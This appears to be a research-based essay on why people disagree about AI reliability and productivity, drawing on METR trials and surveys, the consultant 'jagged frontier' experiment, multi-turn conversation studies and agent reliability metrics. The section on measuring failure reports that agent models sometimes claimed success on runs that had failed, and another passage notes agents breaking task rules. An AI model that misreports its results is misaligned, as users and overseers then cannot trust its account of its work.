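Other problems make the estimates harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the work without AI looks faster than it was. Developers who ran an agent in the background while doing something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation, so the times with and without AI weren't always for the same work.

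Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. The follow-up can't show whether the perception gap has changed, because it has no reliable measure of the speedup to compare with what developers believed. Participants in METR's fixed-task pilot couldn't withhold tasks, but the pilot can't measure the speedup either, because everyone in it used AI.

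### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. About half regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Those answers can all be correct. People who get AI take on different tasks, and the ones they add often weren't worth doing before. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. AI makes pull requests five times faster and doesn't help with documents.

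| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 5 | 1 |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 0.8 | 4 |

The engineer's old workload would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, so AI makes the old tasks 1.67 times as fast. The new workload would have taken 24 hours without AI (4 for the documents and 20 for the pull requests), so AI makes the new tasks 3 times as fast. To compare the value of the two workloads, the example assumes that documents and pull requests are most useful in combination:

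value = √(documents × pull requests)

That gives √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 before AI and √(4 × 4) = 4 with it, which is 2.24 times as much. The engineer who says "I work three times as fast" is right about today's tasks, but produces only a little over twice as much value. A manager who looks at the results might think the engineer is exaggerating, although neither has made a mistake.

METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Using AI to build an interactive dashboard for a small dataset might save two days over building it by hand, but that isn't a real saving if nobody would have built it otherwise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI write much more code but don't release as much new software. Cadillac tasks may be one reason. Another is that colleagues have to review the extra code, which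 *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) identifies as a bottleneck.

In METR's analysis, the increase in value lies between the speed-up on old tasks and the speed-up on new ones. That holds only if people know how much AI helps with each kind of task and divide their time accordingly. Someone who wrongly believes that AI is fast at a task will do too much of it, and the increase in value could then fall below both speed-ups. The difference between speed and value therefore explains some claims that seem inflated, but people can also misjudge either one.

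The survey has several signs that some respondents misjudged their gains. METR looked closely at the seven who gave a figure of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and it concluded that both were overstating the change. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they are more accurate because they know about the early-2025 trial, but they may also be overcorrecting or doing work that AI helps with less.

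The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR removed ten respondents whose answers contained too many contradictions, but this would not catch answers that were consistent and wrong. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down most of the developers in the first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be true, but there is no way to check whether the respondents remember correctly.

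### Estimates from transcripts and code

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at what people did with AI instead of asking what they gained. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, which it inferred from when they typed messages. The results ranged from about 1.5 times as fast for one person to 13 times for another.

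METR treats these figures as a rough upper bound. People open Claude Code for tasks they expect it to help with, so the transcripts leave out the rest of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI, also inflate the figures. They made up about 47% of the time one employee estimated for eight pieces of work.

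When METR asked several of the employees how much faster Claude Code had made them, they all gave lower figures than the transcripts did. That is the reverse of the early-2025 result, but it doesn't show that people now underestimate AI. The transcript figures were probably too high, because the language model usually gave longer times than people did in the 34 cases where METR could compare them. METR's employees are also well aware that they are supposed to be sceptical, which may have lowered their answers.

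The employee with the largest speed-up ran more than two agents at once on average, while most of the others usually ran one. The early-2025 trial timed one task at a time, so it would have missed much of the benefit of working in parallel. Denicola drew a similar conclusion from his own experience. He would now write detailed instructions for all nine of his AI tasks, run them simultaneously and review one agent's code while the others worked, so it wouldn't matter if one got stuck for half an hour.

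Kwa tried to work out the gain at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa's simplest model assumes that

research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as planning and writing, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code raises research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's best guess is lower, about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code.

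Kwa's estimate relies on the amount of code as a measure of work done. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code with AI for tasks of similar difficulty. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the estimate drops to around 2. It would also be too high if researchers write code because it has become fun. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

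Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in March 2026. They may be exaggerating, but Kwa's figure excludes AI's help with work other than coding, so the two numbers don't have to match. If Kwa is roughly right, these users are correct that AI helps them a great deal, even if they overstate how much.

### What other studies and surveys add

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, suggests that more than one group of developers may see AI too favourably. The review classified 167 results from 27 productivity studies published since 2023. Some results were perceived, such as questionnaire answers, and others were objective, such as the time a task took.

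| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 90 |
| Objective | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% | 77 |

A perception gap would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is weak evidence of one. The perceived and objective results mostly come from different people doing different work, and they often measure different things. A developer's satisfaction can rise while the number of bugs stays the same, and both results would be accurate. Wittig and colleagues also took several results from some studies, so they describe their statistical tests as exploratory.

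Survey design alone can produce part of the difference. Someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it made them less productive. If researchers count every such answer as neutral, they will miss the people whose productivity fell.

Answers can also change implausibly from one year to the next. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% one year to 26% the next. The tools improved a great deal over that year, so they probably weren't saving so many developers so much less time. Developers may now be comparing AI with last year's AI instead of with no AI, or a different mix of people may have answered. Either way, a single year's figure is a poor measure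 of what AI contributes.

### The size of the gap today

There is good evidence that the 16 developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged their gains from AI, but nobody knows how large the error would be now. When METR published its survey in 2026, that trial was the only study it knew of that had measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people on the same measure.

Applying the old error to new claims doesn't work, because the answer depends on how one applies it. Take a user who reports working three times as fast, or spending 67% less time on tasks. In early 2025 the developers overestimated their time savings by 39 percentage points. Subtracting that from 67% leaves a saving of 28%, which would make the user about 1.4 times as fast. But the developers' tasks also took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (71 minutes instead of 48). If the same is true of this user's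 tasks, the user is about twice as fast. Both calculations leave a substantial gain, but there's no strong reason to trust either for different people using much better models.

Misjudgement can explain why users disagree only if some users are more wrong than others. If everyone overestimated AI's benefits by the same amount, enthusiasts and sceptics would be as far apart as if everyone were accurate. The low estimates from METR's staff suggest that errors may differ between people, since what people have read about AI could influence how much they think it helps them, but no study has measured by how much.

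Users who misjudge how much time they save may still be right about reliability. The developers in the early-2025 trial rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code they accepted. They saw that the models often failed but wrongly thought they were saving time anyway. In the research that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, developers likewise often reported productivity gains while criticising the tools as inaccurate.

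## The view that users are describing different tasks

Two people can use the same model, remember accurately how it performed and still disagree about its reliability, because they use it for different tasks. One lawyer may mostly use Claude to shorten letters, while a colleague mostly uses it to look for precedents. Both would say they use AI for legal work, but they are judging its reliability on different tasks.

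On this view, users can disagree without any of them being out of date or mistaken. But the explanation only works if the model's abilities are uneven in ways people can't easily foresee. If models failed more often at whatever people find harder, the two lawyers could compare their tasks and quickly see why their results differ.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) call this unevenness a "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier separates tasks where a model's help improves people's work from tasks where it makes their work worse. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it, even if they are steps in the same project. Early chatbots, for example, were good at coming up with ideas but often got basic arithmetic wrong.

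Karpathy attributes the boundary's shape partly to training, in which models get the most practice on tasks that a program can score. Dell'Acqua and colleagues focus more on why users can't see where the boundary lies. A model's wrong answers can be as plausible as its right ones, and developers give little guidance on what their models do well. People therefore learn by trial and error, and those who try different tasks learn different lessons.

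### The consultant experiment

The idea comes from a randomized trial that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They released the results that September and published the journal version in 2026. The participants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, which was the most capable model available at the time but is now several generations old.

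About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a fictional company. Their 18 tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other 373 used a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts.

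The researchers chose the tasks to fall on opposite sides of the frontier. They tested the shoe tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 produced useful work from simple prompts. They designed the brand task to be misleading. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion, and GPT-4 tended to get the task wrong if a user simply pasted everything in.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
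|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand task** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 improved quality by 30% to 34% and helped people work about a quarter faster. On the brand task, it also made people faster, but they were right 19 percentage points less often on average. Both groups with GPT-4, including the one that received the overview, did worse than the group without GPT-4, and both differences were significant at the 0.005 level. People who received the overview were right less often than those who had only GPT-4, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

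The experiment shows that AI can both help and harm professionals within the same kind of job, but not how often AI does harm. The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail, and they used only one. If they had picked a case at random from BCG's files, GPT-4 might have helped with it.

The two halves of the experiment also used different measures. The shoe tasks had no right answer, so graders rated the quality of the work. The brand task was measured mainly by whether the recommendation was correct. The groups with GPT-4 also scored higher on the brand task when other graders, who didn't know the correct answer, rated how coherent the recommendations were. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the difference between how good work looks and whether it is right, rather than from the difference between the tasks.

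The researchers checked whether the shoe graders, who were business students, had been too easy to impress. Footwear design specialists regraded all 18 tasks and found an even larger improvement, of 36% to 39%. But when specialists judged the individual shoe ideas on creativity alone, the improvement was only 12% to 14%. Nobody had to make or sell the shoes, so it is unknown whether the better-rated plans would have worked.

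### When a task beyond the model does harm

AI can help people with tasks that it can't do alone. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of 573 people, described in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. They gave consultants data science tasks that were outside the consultants' skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Those with access to ChatGPT and training in using it scored higher on all three tasks than those without, though not as high as expert data scientists.

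A simple model helps to explain why AI harmed one group of consultants and helped the other. Suppose that people accept the AI's answer in a share r of cases and otherwise rely on their own:

success = r × m + (1 − r) × h

Here m is how often the AI is right and h is how often the person would be right alone. Access to AI lowers success whenever m is smaller than h. The consultants in the brand task could lose a lot of accuracy this way, because they were right 84.5% of the time without AI. If GPT-4's own answer was always wrong (m = 0), the results imply that only about 16% of those with GPT-4 accepted it, as did 29% of those who also had the overview.

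Someone who would almost certainly fail a task alone has little to lose by using AI. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools access to AI. Some of the tasks were part of their training, and others were chosen to go beyond it. AI helped with every type of task, with gains of 26 to 31 percentage points on those beyond their training. The gains tended to be larger where apprentices without AI did worst, as the equation predicts for a small h. The tasks beyond the apprentices' training may still have been within the AI's abilities.

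The equation fits the data science trial less well because it assumes that people use either the AI's answer or their own. Those consultants apparently combined their judgement with ChatGPT's technical skill to get further than either could alone. So whether a task is "outside the frontier" depends partly on who is doing it and how they use the model.

### Whether the boundary is still jagged

Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that the frontier "is not fixed" and that a new model may bring any given task inside it. The brand task is therefore poor evidence of what current models get wrong. The more lasting result is that people in the same job gain from AI on some tasks and lose on others that seem similar.

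Other organisations have found the same pattern with different tasks. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment in which the group with AI produced work of 17% higher quality on a document task and improved its completion time by 34%. On a data task, AI lowered quality by 12% and made no significant difference to the time taken. Those figures are also dated now, but they show that the split wasn't limited to consultants or to a single trick question.

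*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026), published in July, reports a more recent experiment that randomly assigned 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company to work with or without generative AI. Everyone did three tasks, which Klier calls knowledge acquisition, packaging and creation. *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, a project page from the German university KIT that appears to describe the same experiment, calls them information retrieval, summarization and idea generation.

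AI made people faster at summarizing, coming up with ideas, and finding information. It improved the quality of their summaries and ideas but lowered the quality of the information they found. With AI, the quality of summaries and ideas also varied less from person to person, mostly because weaker workers caught up, while the quality of the information people found varied more.

Two colleagues who use AI to look things up are more likely to have different experiences than two who use it to summarise reports. One possible reason is that a worker can check a summary against the original text, but has to look up a fact again to check it. If some people do that and others don't, their results will differ.

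The frontier may also be less pronounced in ordinary work than in experiments designed to find it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that AI saves time on 140 of 156 work tasks and adds time on ten, mostly tasks that involve physical coordination or customer complaints. Some of those ten increases may be due to chance, since the estimate for a single task can depend on as few as 30 people. The average saving is only 1.9%, but it reaches 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis. On these figures, users who disagree would typically be someone who saves noticeable time and someone who saves almost none, and less often someone AI helps and someone it slows down.

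Even tasks with the same name can differ. Handling customer complaints took longer with AI in that study, yet *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant shortened customer service chats in a large randomized experiment at the online retailer Alibaba. A complaint about a missing parcel needs very different work from one about a builder's unfinished kitchen, though both are customer complaints.

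### How the mix of tasks changes what users see

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of type A tasks and 50% of type B tasks. Two people each give it 200 tasks. Type A makes up 90% of the first person's tasks and 20% of the second person's.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Type A tasks | 180 | 40 |
| Successes on type A | 171 | 38 |
| Type B tasks | 20 | 160 |
| Successes on type B | 10 | 80 |
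| Total successes | 181 of 200 (about 91%) | 118 of 200 (59%) |

The first user says the model is right about nine times in ten, and the second says it is right six times in ten. Both counted correctly, and the model is equally reliable for both users on each type of task. Neither user's overall figure would be much use to the other, but separate rates for type A and type B would be useful to both.

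The difference between the users is the difference in the model's success rates multiplied by the difference in their shares of type A:

(0.95 − 0.50) × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.315, or 31.5 percentage points

Users will therefore agree if the model is equally good at both types, or if they have the same mix of tasks. A better model won't necessarily reduce their disagreement. If a new version succeeds on 90% of type B tasks, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. If it instead raises type A to 99% and leaves type B at 50%, both users benefit but the gap grows to 34.3 points. If Karpathy is right that models improve fastest at technical work, progress may have increased disagreement between some users.

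The mix of tasks can also make a stronger model look worse than a weaker one. Suppose the second user switches to a model that succeeds on 97% of type A tasks and 60% of type B tasks. Their success rate rises to about 67%, still far below the first user's 91% with the weaker model. Fable 5 may have looked slightly worse than Opus 4.8 in Hua's data because developers saved their harder work for Fable 5.

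Users can also change their mix of tasks. If the second user notices the pattern and stops handing over type B tasks, the original model's success rate rises from 59% to 95%, even though the model hasn't improved. A person who says that AI has become reliable may therefore have learned which tasks not to give it. Noticing the pattern is harder in practice than in the example, because real tasks aren't labeled by type and the user has to work out what the failures have in common from a series of successes and failures.

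### The same task, worded or divided differently

Two people may also want the same thing done but ask for it differently. A shop manager might ask a model to reply to a customer whose parcel arrived late, but not mention that the shop never refunds postage, that the customer has complained before, or that the replacement is already on its way. The model has to guess at all three. If it has an 80% chance of guessing each one acceptably, and the guesses are independent, the reply is acceptable only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). If a second manager mentions two of the three points, the rate rises to 80%.

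The first manager may not realise that anything was missing, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial had the same trouble with project rules that nobody had written down.

Users can also supply every requirement but spread them over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took problems with complete instructions and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will need to have 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the details one at a time, ending with the melting.

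Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and eight melt, leaving a gain of 12, so reaching 60 takes five hours. The user doesn't mention the melting until the last message. A model that answers earlier is likely to divide 60 by 20 and say three hours, which it then has to correct.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. The models scored 90% on average when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The paper also gives the drop as 35% and as 39%, presumably because it averages the results in different ways. Scores fell even when the user sent only two messages.

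The split version had an advantage because the model could try again after each new message, and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct answer. Laban and colleagues attribute the drop to models that answered too early, filled gaps with wrong assumptions, wrote too much, and relied on their own earlier mistakes.

Most of the drop came from inconsistency. When the researchers repeated the same conversation, a model's best results were only slightly worse than when it got the full instruction at the start, but the gap between its best and worst results was much larger. Two people could therefore reveal the same details in the same order and form opposite impressions. Someone who writes out everything at the start would have a better experience.

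Laban and colleagues think conversations with real users probably go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and rarely wandered off the subject. But a real user may spot a wrong assumption and correct it, or start over in a new conversation.

The models were also from early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents can now open a user's files and find some of what the request left out, so the 25-point drop may be much smaller today.

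*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (June 2026) reports that models' caution about cause and effect depends on context, such as the purpose of a request, and that trying to be helpful can override it. In one version of a question, a think tank has produced 30% more reports since it introduced generative AI, and the user asks whether this shows that AI makes knowledge workers more productive. A careful answer would point out that something else might have caused the increase, or that more reports need not mean better work. In the other version, the user's boss has ordered the department to adopt AI to improve productivity, and the user asks for a plan.

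The two versions aren't quite the same task, since the person who wants a plan hasn't asked whether AI works. Many human consultants would simply write the plan too. But the example shows how a researcher and a manager could ask about the same subject and form different views of a model's judgement, because the researcher sees it question a weak claim while the manager sees it assume a similar one is true.

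### Whether users agree once the task is the same

Differences in task and wording don't fully explain the disagreement. Two people who give the same model the same request can still disagree about its reliability after one attempt each, because models generate text partly at random and the same request can produce different answers. If a model succeeds on 80% of attempts and two people try it once each, there is a 32% chance that it works for one and fails for the other (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

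Disagreement caused by luck fades with use. After ten attempts, one person could easily have seen six successes and another ten. After 200 attempts, nearly everyone would have seen a success rate between 74% and 86%, as long as one failure didn't make the next more likely. Luck can therefore explain why two people disagree after trying a chatbot for an afternoon, but not after using it every day for a year.

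The consultant experiment gives some idea of what happens when people do the same task with the same model. On the shoe tasks, the results were uniform. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would outscore a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time, or 98% if that consultant also had the overview. Consultants who discussed those tasks with each other would probably have agreed that GPT-4 was good at them.

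They would have had more to disagree about on the brand task. About 71% of the people using GPT-4 got the right answer and 29% got the wrong one, although they all had the same spreadsheet, interviews and model. They wrote their own prompts, so wording may account for some of the split. The rest would have to come from what they did with GPT-4's answer, such as whether they checked it against the interviews.

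Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found large differences between people even on a shared task. They randomly assigned participants, who stood in for early-career knowledge workers, to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model improved performance on average, but some people gained a great deal while others gained little or did worse. Participants' skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who would benefit, while their grades and prior knowledge did not.

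Part of that skill is wording, which supports the view that users disagree because they ask for things differently. But filtering and checking come after the model has answered, so better wording alone wouldn't remove the differences. When Anand and Idan gave people conceptual maps to structure their work, the results became more even, which suggests that some of the variation came from how people approached the task. Workers' existing skill can also matter. At Alibaba, where all the agents had the same assistant and the same job, the weaker ones gained the most and the best ones did worse.

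These experiments support the claim that the task matters, since AI helped people randomly assigned to use it on some tasks and hurt their performance on others. They give much less support to the claim that users would agree if they did the same task. That claim seems roughly true for work the model does well and false for work it often gets wrong.

A stricter test would show experienced users the same request and answer and have them judge whether the answer was good enough. None of these experiments did that, but the coherence scores from the brand task suggest that people would still disagree. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, while correct recommendations written without it scored about 6. Only about 20 people without AI got the answer wrong, so the estimate for wrong answers is imprecise. A manager who judged the reports by their arguments would have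 preferred many of the wrong ones, which a manager who checked the interview notes would have rejected.

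## The view that users count success and cost differently

Two people can look at the same model output and disagree about whether it worked. Suppose an agent repairs the checkout page of an online shop. The page works again, but the agent has copied forty lines of code from elsewhere in the project. The shop's owner considers the repair a success, but the programmer rejects it because they will have to keep both copies consistent for years.

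People can also agree about every result and still judge the model differently. One user may need it to succeed every time, while another is happy with one good answer in three. Checking each answer may also take one user a minute and another an hour.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that succeeds on 90% of its runs will seem dependable to someone who uses it occasionally and reads each result. Someone who leaves it running unattended for eight nights needs eight successes in a row, and the chance of that is 0.9⁸, or 43%, if the runs are independent. Someone who runs the model eight times and keeps the best answer will almost always get a good one.

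Researchers have a measure for each of the last two:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Here p is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

The 43% figure assumes that the model has the same 90% chance of success on every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates differences between tasks from variation between repeated attempts at one task. A second model that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 90% rather than 43%. Its users can learn which tasks to avoid, whereas the first model could fail on any task.

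Current models show both patterns. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra, at its low effort setting, on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. Astra fully succeeded in 87.2% of runs. It succeeded all five times on 42 tasks, failed every time on six, and had mixed results on two. If the failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have succeeded all five times on only about half of them (0.872⁵ ≈ 50%). A user can therefore almost always learn from one attempt whether Astra can do such a task, and trying again rarely helps.

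Repeated runs matter far more on difficult programming work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to large software projects. Practising engineers wrote the tasks, and the researchers kept those that were hard for current models. Each model tried each task five times.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 15 | 9 |
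| Tasks with full credit at least once | 36 | 47 |
| Average score, including partial credit | 63.7% | 67.3% |

Someone who gives a model a task and leaves it unsupervised has reason to prefer Astra, while someone who starts several attempts and keeps the one that works has reason to prefer Opus. The difference between the models' average scores could be chance, so it doesn't show which is better overall.

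Users also differ in how much they value unfinished work. Four of the other models in the test earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but with partial credit they averaged 32% to 40%. An engineer who can complete a half-finished change may find these models useful, but for someone who can't program, they fail almost every time.

The success rate that a user demands also changes which tasks a model seems able to do. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's estimates for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. Two people relying on these measurements could therefore disagree, with one saying that GPT-5 handled two-hour tasks and the other unwilling to give it anything longer than half an hour.

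Some users may not know that a run has failed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. Every model sometimes reported success on a run that failed when the researchers regraded its saved output. A user who reads only the agent's closing message would count those runs as successes. Results also varied when the same task was repeated. Depending on the model, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five identical runs.

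### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure agents' reliability separately from their success rate. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance isn't enough, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all.

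| Dimension | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run each task five times and compare the outcomes, the actions taken and the resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Reword the request, change data formats or make tools fail, then compare accuracy with normal conditions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task, then compare the rating with the outcome |
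| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have another model search the record of each run for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount |

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

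Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Their preprint mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, an error they have corrected. For robustness, they divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the requests scores 0.75.

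To score predictability, they average the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), then subtract that average from 1. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task if it succeeds (1 − 0.1²) and 0.19 if it fails (1 − 0.9²). The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of this score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

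Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a very small one on GAIA. Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate more accurately. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which particular answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check. Most models handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Outcomes remained inconsistent from run to run.

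How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how reliability is scored. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and every agent scores at least 0.84 on it, so robustness had little room to rise.

The consistency measure also scores steady failure the same as steady success. If an old model fails a task in all five runs and a new model succeeds in four of five, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0.36, although nearly any user would call the new model more dependable. The least accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, higher than several agents that solve 50% to 71% of the tasks. So the finding means that success rates have risen faster than repeatability and predictability,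 not that new models fail as often as old ones.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would automatically be consistent. But they reply that current models are far from perfect, and that two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

Later models have only partly changed the result. The final version of the paper adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton reports that their reliability grew much more slowly, and that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The study doesn't include GPT-6 or Claude Fable. The repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a newer model can be very consistent on tasks well within its ability, but less so near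 its limit. Astra failed at least once on 21 of the 36 difficult programming tasks that it had shown it could solve. Those runs measure only the consistency of outcomes, so they can't show whether Astra is also better at recognising its own mistakes.

How much an agent's failures matter to a user depends on whether somebody reads the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. A programmer who reviews each suggestion could find such an agent reliable enough, while a manager who wants to automate customer refunds could reject it, even if they agree on how often it fails.

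### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Programmers often judge AI-written code by running automated tests, which check whether it behaves as expected. The people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference between passing a benchmark's tests and being accepted by a project's maintainers. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a problem counts as solved if the agent's fix passes the tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know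 whether a person or an AI had written the code.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% acceptance as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test results, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

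Although they passed the tests, some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of fixes that maintainers would accept barely rose, but many fixes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Someone who judged the upgrade by the tests would have seen a much better model, while a maintainer would still have rejected most of the same fixes.

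Maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted, even though they judged those fixes to be 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Programmers therefore disagree about AI-written code partly because they disagree about code in general.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the AI's job easier. In an earlier study, METR's staff compared test results with their own review of one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the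 newer study, so METR doesn't consider the two studies' results strictly comparable.

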